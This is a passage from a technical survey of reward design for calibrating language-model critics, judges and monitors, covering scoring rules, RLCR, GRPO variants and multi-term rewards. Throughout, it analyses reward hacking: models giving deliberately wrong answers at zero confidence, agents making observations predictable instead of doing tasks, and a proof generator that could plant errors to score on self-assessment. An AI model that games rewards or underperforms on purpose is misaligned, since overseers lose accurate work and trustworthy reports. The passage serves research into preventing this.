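The logarithmic score is −ln c for a right verdict and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is also proper, because its average is lowest when p/c = (1 − p)/(1 − c), which happens only at c = p. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence scores 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. Developers who use it normally clip the confidence to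 a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

### Linear and absolute-error scores

A simpler reward would pay c for a right verdict and charge c for a wrong one. Its average is

pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1)

This is linear in c, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. A critic that is 51% sure should report 100%, and one that is 49% sure should report 0%. *ProCrit* also includes a term linear in the critic's score in the reward for its sarcasm critic, which pushes the score towards the extremes in the same way.

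Absolute error, |c − y|, has the same fault, though it looks closer to the Brier score. Since y is either 0 or 1, the average error is p − c(2p − 1), which is again a straight line in c. If p is 70%, reporting 70% confidence gives an average error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding this penalty to the reward to discourage inflated confidence, but it would encourage inflated confidence whenever the model is more likely right than wrong.

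Absolute error rewards reporting the median of the possible outcomes, and squared error rewards reporting their mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the median is 0 or 1, while the mean is the probability of a yes. With more than two outcomes, the median can fall in the middle, which is why 0.5 was the best hedge for the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier in the earlier example. Comparing the confidence with the share of right answers across many attempts would also reduce the problem, because the median share is usually close to the true probability.

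### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence. Its reward is a point for a right answer minus the Brier score:

R = y − (c − y)²

An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the scores are 0.19 and −0.01.

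The theorem has two parts. First, for any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. This holds because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Second, among answers reported with honest confidence, the average reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. The model therefore has no reason to choose a worse answer just because it can predict more reliably whether that answer is right.

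The team tested RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. For training, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The last row of the table is a calculation.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
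| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Same model, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Same model, then a Brier reward for the confidence alone | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Always stating 62% | 62.0% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. The improvement over always stating 62% confidence is much smaller, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.24. So most of the reduction in the Brier score came from no longer stating near-certainty, and a smaller part came from stating lower confidence on doubtful answers.

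On a group of maths datasets, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Calibration also improved on six kinds of question that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, where the error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the ordinary reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. The gain also varied by model. In HotpotQA tests, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

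Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even without that analysis, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction to reflect.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in a different way. Suppose each user has a threshold t and sees the answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and withholding the answer earns 2t − 1, which is higher for more cautious users. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly the RLCR reward. In effect, this reward trains a monitor for every threshold that a developer might later choose. Telling the model the threshold in its prompt is more direct, but it worked badly. The model's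 refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and was too high even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

A proper score determines which policy is best, but training still has to find that policy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning uses only the confidence values a model actually samples. If a critic always writes "95%", it is never rewarded for writing "60%", even when 60% would score higher. This may explain the result in the third row of the table, where the starting model put nearly all its confidences above 90% and the trained model's confidences were hardly better than a constant.

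Supervised training avoids this limit. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the Brier score for every confidence from 0 to 100 and averages these scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to that confidence. Training can then make the model more likely to state a confidence of 60%, even if it would almost never have written that number before. On HotpotQA, this reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

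### When a wrong answer pays more

RLCR gives equal weight to the point for a right answer and the Brier score. Suppose a developer who cares more about calibration multiplies the Brier term by k:

R = y − k(c − y)²

An honest answer with success probability p now earns on average

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k(1 − p))

The model has another option, which is to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence. Then y and c are both zero, so the reward is exactly 0. Honesty earns less than that when

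p < 1 − 1/k

If k is 1 or less, a deliberately wrong answer never earns a higher expected reward than the model's best answer. If k is 2, it does whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If k is 4, the threshold is 75%. Tan and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, call giving wrong answers for a higher reward "confidence reward hacking".

For example, suppose a critic checking the earlier algebra solution must name the first wrong step and is 40% sure that it is step 4. Step 1 only squares both sides, and the critic can see that it is sound.

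| Weight k | Name step 4 with 40% confidence | Name step 1 with 0% confidence | Honesty pays more when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | above 0% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 | above 0% |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0 | above 50% |
| 4 | −0.56 | 0 | above 75% |

With a weight of 2, training would favour naming step 1. The critic would then be perfectly calibrated on its hardest cases, since it would say 0% and always be wrong, but it would no longer give its best guess about the fault. A guess with a 40% chance of finding the right step in a long proof could save a reviewer a lot of time.

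A critic has less incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer when the verdict has only two options. It can be certain that one verdict is wrong only if it knows the other is right, and giving the right one earns the full point. If the critic is unsure, the likelier verdict still has the higher expected reward, whatever the weight on the Brier score. When the likelier verdict has probability p of being right, its expected reward is higher by 2p − 1, because both verdicts have the same expected Brier score if the critic reports its confidence honestly.

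The loophole returns if the reward counts refusals or unreadable outputs as wrong, because the critic can then be certain of being wrong without knowing anything about the work. The more likely of two verdicts has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a refusal can score higher than an honest verdict only when k is above 2. With k = 3 and a 60% chance of being right, an honest verdict scores -0.12 on average, while a refusal with 0% confidence scores 0.

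Developers can remove the loophole by asking the critic for a single probability that the work is faulty, with no separate verdict. The critic can't change whether someone else's work is faulty, whereas the model in RLCR controls whether its own answer is right, which is the event it predicts. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for models that compare two answers. Each judge states the probability that the second answer is better, and an unreadable output gets the lowest possible score, so a judge never gains by producing one.

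### Experiments on confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this hack. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their theorem, for smooth rewards, has two conditions:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c, and this value is never negative
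- f(0) ≥ g(0), taking each as the limit when confidence approaches zero

The first condition makes honest reporting optimal. If the model raises its reported confidence slightly above 70%, it must gain 30 units of reward when the answer is right for every 70 it loses when the answer is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected gain and loss cancel, so the small change doesn't raise the expected reward. The second condition keeps the reward from favoring wrong answers. If a wrong answer at zero confidence earned more than a right one, the model would earn more by making its worst answers even less likely to be right.

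For a Brier term with weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, which gives the same limit of k ≤ 1. An unclipped logarithmic score fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. With a weight of 1, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. If confidences are clipped to between about 0.5% and 99.5%, the weight must be no more than 0.19 to remove this incentive.

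The team then trained three small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The training data came from two maths datasets (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and two versions of HotpotQA, one with paragraphs removed at random. Only Qwen2.5-3B was trained on all four, and the table shows its accuracy on some of these datasets.

| Reward | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
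|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| With Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| With Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| With logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA with gaps, doubling the Brier weight reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 44% on medium ones and 53% on hard ones. This matches the prediction that models give up where they are least likely to succeed. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer looking only at calibration would see an improvement, and one looking at average accuracy might miss the drop if easy questions outnumbered hard ones.

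The theory doesn't predict how far the hack will spread. On DeepMath, the model's accuracy fell to zero even on easy questions, although a model rewarded only for correct answers got more than half of them right. Early in training, when it was weaker, the first model may have learned to give up, and then had no successful attempts to learn from. On BigMath, the same reward did almost no harm, even on hard questions where giving up should have earned a higher reward.

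Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with a logarithmic reward. In a simple prediction task designed to be uncertain, their model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, it kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of hacking. That model had 7 billion parameters and Tan's had 3 billion, so size may matter, but the studies also differed in other ways.

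Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward in the study gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It satisfies both conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell from 53.1% to 33.1%, probably because it gives very little reward for attempting hard questions. An honest answer with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.30 under a reward for right answers alone, 0.09 with a Brier term of weight 1, and 0.05 under this reward. Giving up earns 0, so attempting the question is only slightly better. Reducing the Brier weight to 0.5 would raise the average reward under the Brier scheme to about 0.20 and keep the incentive for honesty.

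Safe rewards also differ in how heavily they penalize underconfidence relative to overconfidence. If the true probability is 70%, the Brier score penalizes stating 50% or 90% equally, by 0.04. Under the reward just described, the penalty is 0.05 for 50% and 0.13 for 90%, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to state too low a probability. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards, some favoring underconfidence and others overconfidence, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward favored. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which produced many badly formatted outputs. For a monitor that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer, underconfidence wastes the reviewer's time and overconfidence lets mistakes through, so the choice of reward depends on which does more harm.

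### Judges and critics

The models in the RLCR and confidence-hacking experiments all answered questions, and none judged another model's work. The arithmetic applies to any critic that chooses which fault to name, but these experiments don't show how readily a critic would learn the trick.

Critics and judges need better calibration. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the confidence of language-model judges significantly overstates how often they are right. The most direct test of a proper scoring rule on such models is in *Judging with Confidence*, where Li and colleagues trained two preference judges on 50,000 comparisons with one yes-or-no label each, then tested them on 1,000 comparisons with ten labels each. Agreement in the table means agreement with the majority label.

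| Method | Gemma-2-9B: agreement | ECE | Brier score | Qwen2.5-7B: agreement | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason and state a probability | 78.9% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 72.4% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 74.0% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 85.8% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 85.5% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 82.4% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

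Temperature scaling leaves the judge unchanged and divides its raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. For Gemma, it gave slightly better calibration than reinforcement learning with the Brier reward, but the trained judge was better at telling the better answer from the worse one, which scaling can't improve. For Qwen, the Brier reward improved both calibration and the ability to tell the answers apart.

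The experiment also shows that a model can learn how much raters disagree from one label per comparison. If 80% of raters prefer the second answer, each label is yes or no, but the model gets the best average Brier score by predicting 80%. Reinforcement learning gave Gemma a Brier score of 0.09, better than the 0.13 from imitation training on the same total number of labels, with ten labels for each of 5,000 comparisons. However, the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges mostly learned to predict how Gemini's answers vary.

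*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a code critic on test results. The critic writes a short diagnosis, then a pass-or-fail verdict, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "pass". The main training term is a logarithmic score, applied as a supervised loss rather than a reward. A second term pushes the critic's confidence in passing programs at least 20 percentage points above its confidence in failing programs for the same task. This helps separate the two groups but can hurt calibration, because the correct confidences for two programs may be 55% and 45%.

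The critic's scores then help to train the model that writes the code. For each program i in a group, the training advantage is

Aᵢ + αρSᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the usual advantage from the tests, Sᵢ is the critic's score relative to the rest of the group, and α is a fixed weight of 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the critic ranks the programs badly, its influence shrinks towards zero. Average accuracy on six coding benchmarks rose from 44.9% with test results alone to 48.3% with this method. Cao and He call this a calibrated advantage, but rank correlation measures only order, so a critic that halved all its confidences would change its calibration and keep the same ρ. If every program in a group fails, the test results contain no order to compare with, so the critic presumably adds nothing where the tests are least informative.

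Another approach estimates confidence without changing the judge's answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses the Brier score to train a linear model on a judge's internal activations. The judge gets no reward for confidence, so it has no incentive to give wrong verdicts, but it also doesn't learn to state or explain its uncertainty.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, likewise correct a judge's probabilities without training it on a calibration reward. Their method has four steps:

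1. Ask the judge whether an answer is correct and read off the probability it gives to "correct".
2. Ask again with the options in reverse order, and average the two probabilities to remove any preference for one position.
3. Adjust the average with a formula that has two fitted parameters.
4. Freeze everything and use the adjusted probability as the reward for training another model.

The formula in step 3 is

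r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and σ converts the result back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled maths answers written by other models. They got a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which turns a raw probability of 70% into 58%.

The researchers' company, FuturixAI, built the judge, which has about 26 billion parameters. It supplied the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems without using the answer key. Over the 25,600 answers the smaller model wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge based on the same underlying model and given the same kind of adjustment. The gap between the judge's average probability and the true share of right answers stayed steady, so there was no sign that the smaller model was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

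With the better-calibrated judge, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key. A random reward gave 72.8%, and the ordinary judge gave 75.5%. The difference between the two judges is within the margin of error for one training run each, so it is unclear whether better calibration produced a better model. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so a judge that ranks them correctly can be useful even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

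The same judge can spread its probability over all the steps of a solution instead of naming one. A critic that does this never has to commit to a step, so it can't be rewarded for naming a wrong one. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the judge had an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on steps. To check the flagged steps in failed solutions, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the smaller model continue from just before and just after each one. It reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it started before the step and 6.9% when it started after it. With randomly chosen steps, the two rates were about equal.

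The adjustment worked less well when the mix of answers changed. On problems the smaller model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. On code, answers it rated above 90% were right only 74% of the time. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled code answers reduced the calibration error on code from 0.14 to 0.09.

This problem is larger for monitors trained on balanced data. Suppose one is calibrated on its training data and gives a transcript a 90% chance of misbehaviour, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of real transcripts contain misbehaviour, the odds fall by a factor of 49, and the true chance is about 16%. A random sample of 100 real transcripts would contain about two examples of misbehaviour, so refitting the formula on real traffic would take far more labels than it did for code.

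## Combining the terms and choosing weights

A critic may earn separate scores for detection, explanation, correction and calibration, but reinforcement learning ranks critiques by a single number. The rule for combining the scores determines which failures a critic can make up for with higher scores on the others. Under some rules, for example, a fix that happens to work can make up for reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

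### Five ways to combine scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score r by a fixed weight w and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

In a weighted sum, a higher score on one term can make up for a lower score on another, at a rate fixed by their weights. If detection has weight 2 and correction has weight 1, two extra points of correction make up for one lost point of detection.

A composite reward can be the product of its scores, as it is for DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier. If any score is zero, the reward is zero, however high the others are. Otherwise, doubling one score cancels out halving another. Multiplying a score by a constant doesn't make it matter more, so a developer who wants to emphasise a score has to raise it to a power.

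With a gate, like the one on the explanation bonus for preference critics, nothing can make up for missing the required level, but a high score on one term behind the gate can still offset a low score on another.

Training in stages rewards different skills at different times. Critique-RL, for example, trained verdicts before correction. While the reward has only one term, there is no trade-off between terms, but later training can erode the earlier skill unless its term stays in the reward.

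Adaptive weighting also sums the terms, but the weights change during training, usually to favour terms that lag behind. This changes the trade-off between terms, so the ranking of two critiques can reverse as training proceeds.

To compare the rules, suppose two critiques both correctly call a solution faulty. Critique A identifies the real fault, but its fix fails and its confidence is only about 55%. Critique B invents a fault, but its fix happens to work and its confidence is 100%. The calibration score is one minus the Brier penalty. The sum weights each term by a quarter. The gate gives 0.5 plus a quarter of each of the correction and calibration scores if the verdict and explanation are both correct, and zero otherwise.

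| Critique | Detection | Explanation | Correction | Calibration | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives B, the critique with the invented fault, a higher score than A. A would score higher only if explanation had more than 1.2 times the weight of each other term. The product gives both critiques the same score, and the gate ranks A higher. In a stage that rewards only detection, A and B would tie. Adaptive weights would favour A once explanation had fallen far enough behind the other terms.

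However, this gate rewards the critic for always claiming to be certain, because it counts calibration only when the verdict is right. A right verdict scores best at 100% confidence, and a wrong one scores zero at any confidence. Multiplying detection by calibration creates the same problem. Developers can avoid it by adding the calibration term outside the gate, for both right and wrong verdicts, and keeping its weight within the safe limit for a Brier penalty. B would then score 0.25.

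### Why a term's weight is not its influence

GRPO compares critiques of the same piece of work, so a term that gives every critique in the group the same score has no effect, whatever its weight. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its score varies within the group. Suppose detection and calibration both have weight 1 and vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Detection then contributes 0.25 to the reward's variance and calibration contributes 0.01, so detection accounts for 96% of the total. Calibration would need a weight of 5 to match detection, which is far above the safe limit.

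*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes this bias towards rewards with high variance and corrects it by reweighting each reward according to its variance. Correlation also matters, because two terms that rise and fall together have more combined influence than two unrelated ones. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the normalisation for correlation.

Differences in variance often come from the choice of scale. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools, rewarding them with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Both scores had a nominal weight of 1, but correctness had six times the range.

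A reward term with a small weight can also have a large influence. Suppose four critiques of a hard proof all reach the wrong verdict, and the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. If only one critique is tidy, the rewards are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the tidy critique gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right verdict in a group would get. The advantage would be almost the same if the bonus were 0.001.

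*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game, with a large reward for success and a small one for predicting the next observation. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward, the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. The agents had learned to make their observations predictable instead of doing the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. These agents were not critics, but the same algebra applies to any group in which every sample fails the main task.

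Ease of learning is a third influence. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a maths model for correct answers and for short ones, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy at first fell. On a tool-calling task, however, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. A developer may therefore need a short trial run to find out which term a critic will learn first.

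### Normalising each term separately

Adding scores before normalising them also discards information. Liu and colleagues give an example with two outputs and two yes-or-no terms, so each output totals 0, 1 or 2. GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when one output satisfies neither term, the other gets the same reinforcement whether it satisfies one term or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish sets of scores with the same weighted sum.

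GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) changes the order of the steps:

1. Calculate a separate advantage for each term within the group.
2. Multiply these advantages by their weights and add them.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding terms doesn't make the updates larger.

Totals of 0 and 2 now produce twice the difference that totals of 0 and 1 do. The next table applies both methods to four critiques that all reach the right verdict. The GDPO column omits the batch step, which doesn't change the order.

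| Critique | Explanation | Correction | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fault, failed fix | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Invented fault, working fix | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Another invented fault, working fix | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Invented fault, failed fix | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the true explanation above the working fix only because the true explanation is rarer in this group. If two critiques had named the true fault and one had offered a working fix, GDPO would have ranked the fix higher.

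GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction either. Suppose two of three outputs satisfy only the first term and the other satisfies only the second. Under GDPO's formula, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly unless the terms have different weights, although Liu and colleagues present this as a group that GDPO can learn from and GRPO can't.

In their experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five runs. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached an accuracy of 29.3% but never learned the format, scoring 0%. Removing that division worked for Wang, which suggests that the best normalisation depends on the reward terms.

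### Why a gate worked better than a smaller weight

Liu and colleagues also tested how to make one term take priority. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, then tried lower weights on the length term. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly led the model to exceed the limit more often.

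They then added a gate that rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. The table shows the results on AIME, all with a length weight of 1.

| Length reward | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

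The gate raised accuracy under both methods, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than it was before training. But the gate also led to more overlong answers, as expected when correctness comes first.

The likely reason is that, without the gate, a short wrong answer gets more reward than a long one at any positive weight on problems the model can't solve. Under GRPO, the weight cancels when every answer in a group is wrong. Under GDPO it doesn't cancel, but the model still gets more reward for giving up early. With the gate, neither answer gets any reward, so these problems no longer train the model to be brief.

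A critic's reward could use the same idea by rewarding a working fix only if the critique names a real fault. But the critic then gets no training on fixes from a group of critiques if none of them names a real fault. If 10% of its critiques name one, this will happen in about two thirds of groups of four.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Most reward hacking exploits a term that measures the wrong thing. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that a sum of reasonable terms can also be hacked. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

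A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2 points, while a correct answer that breaks both the format and length rules earns 1. Over those five steps, the combined score for format and length rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2, more than offsetting the lost accuracy. Once most of the sampled answers were short and wrong, few groups contained a correct answer to reinforce, so the model had more trouble recovering.

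Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training from three signals for each term: how far its average score lies below the average of all the terms, how much its score varies, and whether its score has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

The first signal can reverse the incentive by itself. Suppose accuracy is 0.09 and the format and length scores are both 0.94, roughly their values at step 40. If the other two signals are equal across terms, the default settings give accuracy a weight of 2.61 and format and length 0.20 each. A short wrong answer in the right format then earns about 0.4, while a correct answer that breaks both the format and length rules earns 2.61.

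The results below are averages over three maths benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Accuracy fixed at twice the weight of each other term | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
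| More weight for terms that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal fixed weights made the model less accurate than it was at the start. AMRP reversed this, but it lost about 25 points on each of format and length, and its average is the lowest of any trained model in the table. A developer who valued the three terms equally should prefer the method that gives more weight to improving terms. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, so the model can reach the token limit before it closes the required tags, which lowers both the format and length scores. The loss was much smaller with a different base model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, where AMRP raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 and lowered the other two scores by less than a point.

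Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues trained critics. The sums would work the same way for a critic, with an easy verdict replacing format and a true explanation replacing accuracy, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

Adaptive weights would also be risky in a reward that includes calibration. If calibration fell behind, a method like AMRP could raise the weight on a Brier penalty above its safe limit. Some of the Brier penalty is unavoidable when the evidence is unclear, so the method might keep adding weight to a term that can't improve. A developer could prevent both problems by leaving calibration out of the adaptive scheme or capping its weight.

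### Paying a prover to admit its errors

DeepSeekMath-V2 includes a generator, which writes proofs, as well as the verifier. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of its reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

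R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score and R_meta come from the verifier's reward, but here they are applied to the generator's self-assessment, with the verifier's score in place of the expert's. R_score and R_meta are multiplied together, so a correct score can't make up for invented faults. Their product is then added to the proof term, which lets a good proof make up for a bad self-assessment.

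Shao and colleagues say that this reward favours admitting errors over falsely claiming to be correct, and favours fixing errors most of all. The values in the table support this. They are for outputs in the right format, with full marks for R_meta unless the generator invents faults.

| Proof | Self-assessment | From the proof | From the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Calls it correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
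| Correct | Invents a fatal flaw | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Admits them | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Calls it correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Admits it | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Calls it correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that notices a minor error gains 0.12 by admitting it instead of hiding it, and another 0.38 by fixing it. Admitting a fatal flaw gains 0.24.

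The last two rows also allow a version of confidence reward hacking. Suppose the generator has a 10% chance of proving a hard theorem, its failed proofs are fatally flawed, and it can't find the flaws itself. If it tries and calls the result correct, it gets an average reward of 0.10. If it plants an obvious error and reports it, it gets 0.24. Deliberate failure therefore gets a higher reward whenever the chance of success is below 24%. Equal weights of 0.5 would raise that threshold to 50%, which is a good reason to keep the weight on self-assessment small.

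Shao and colleagues do not report any such sabotage, and the generator's strong results suggest it didn't take hold. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate maths competition. Its self-assessments were also useful. On problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated highest out of 32 attempts scored much better than its average proof.

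### Trusting a critic only when it agrees with the tests

In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He set the critic's weight separately for each group of programs by multiplying a fixed 0.5 by a trust factor ρ, the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results. The trust factor rose from 0.18 at the start of joint training to 0.71 at the end, so the critic's typical weight grew from about 0.09 to 0.36.

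If the critic ranks failing programs above passing ones, ρ is negative, which reverses the critic's ranking. The critic's term therefore never favors failing programs over passing ones on balance. It can also distinguish between programs with the same test result, such as two that both fail, but the tests can't show whether that distinction is right.

The trust factor seems to matter a lot. Average accuracy on six coding benchmarks was 45.2% without the critic's term, 46.0% with the trust factor fixed at 1 and 48.3% with the actual factor. When Cao and He trained the critic first and the coding model afterwards, accuracy was 46.2%, which supports training the two together. This is consistent with the success of staged training in Critique-RL, where both stages trained the same critic and the actor stayed fixed. In *ExecuCritic*, the coding model keeps changing, so training the critic beforehand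 leaves out the coding model's later mistakes.

The critic's own training loss is also a weighted sum. Of the two terms described earlier, predicting the test result has weight 1 and ranking passing programs above failing ones has weight 0.5. A third term, for naming the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import, has weight 0.2. It works as a small explanation term, and the test run supplies its labels automatically. The coding model's accuracy fell to 46.3% without the ranking term and to 46.7% without the failure-type term. The critic's calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.213 for a critic that relied on prompting alone.

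### Putting each reward where it belongs

Developers don't always have to merge the terms into one score for the whole output. SCOP, a method from Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trains one model to solve a maths problem, critique its solution and write a correction. Each part earns its own reward at its last token:

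- The solution earns 1 if its answer is right.
- The critique earns the share of sampled corrections that are right, minus 1 if the critique is a "hallucination".
- The correction earns 1 plus a bonus if its answer is right.

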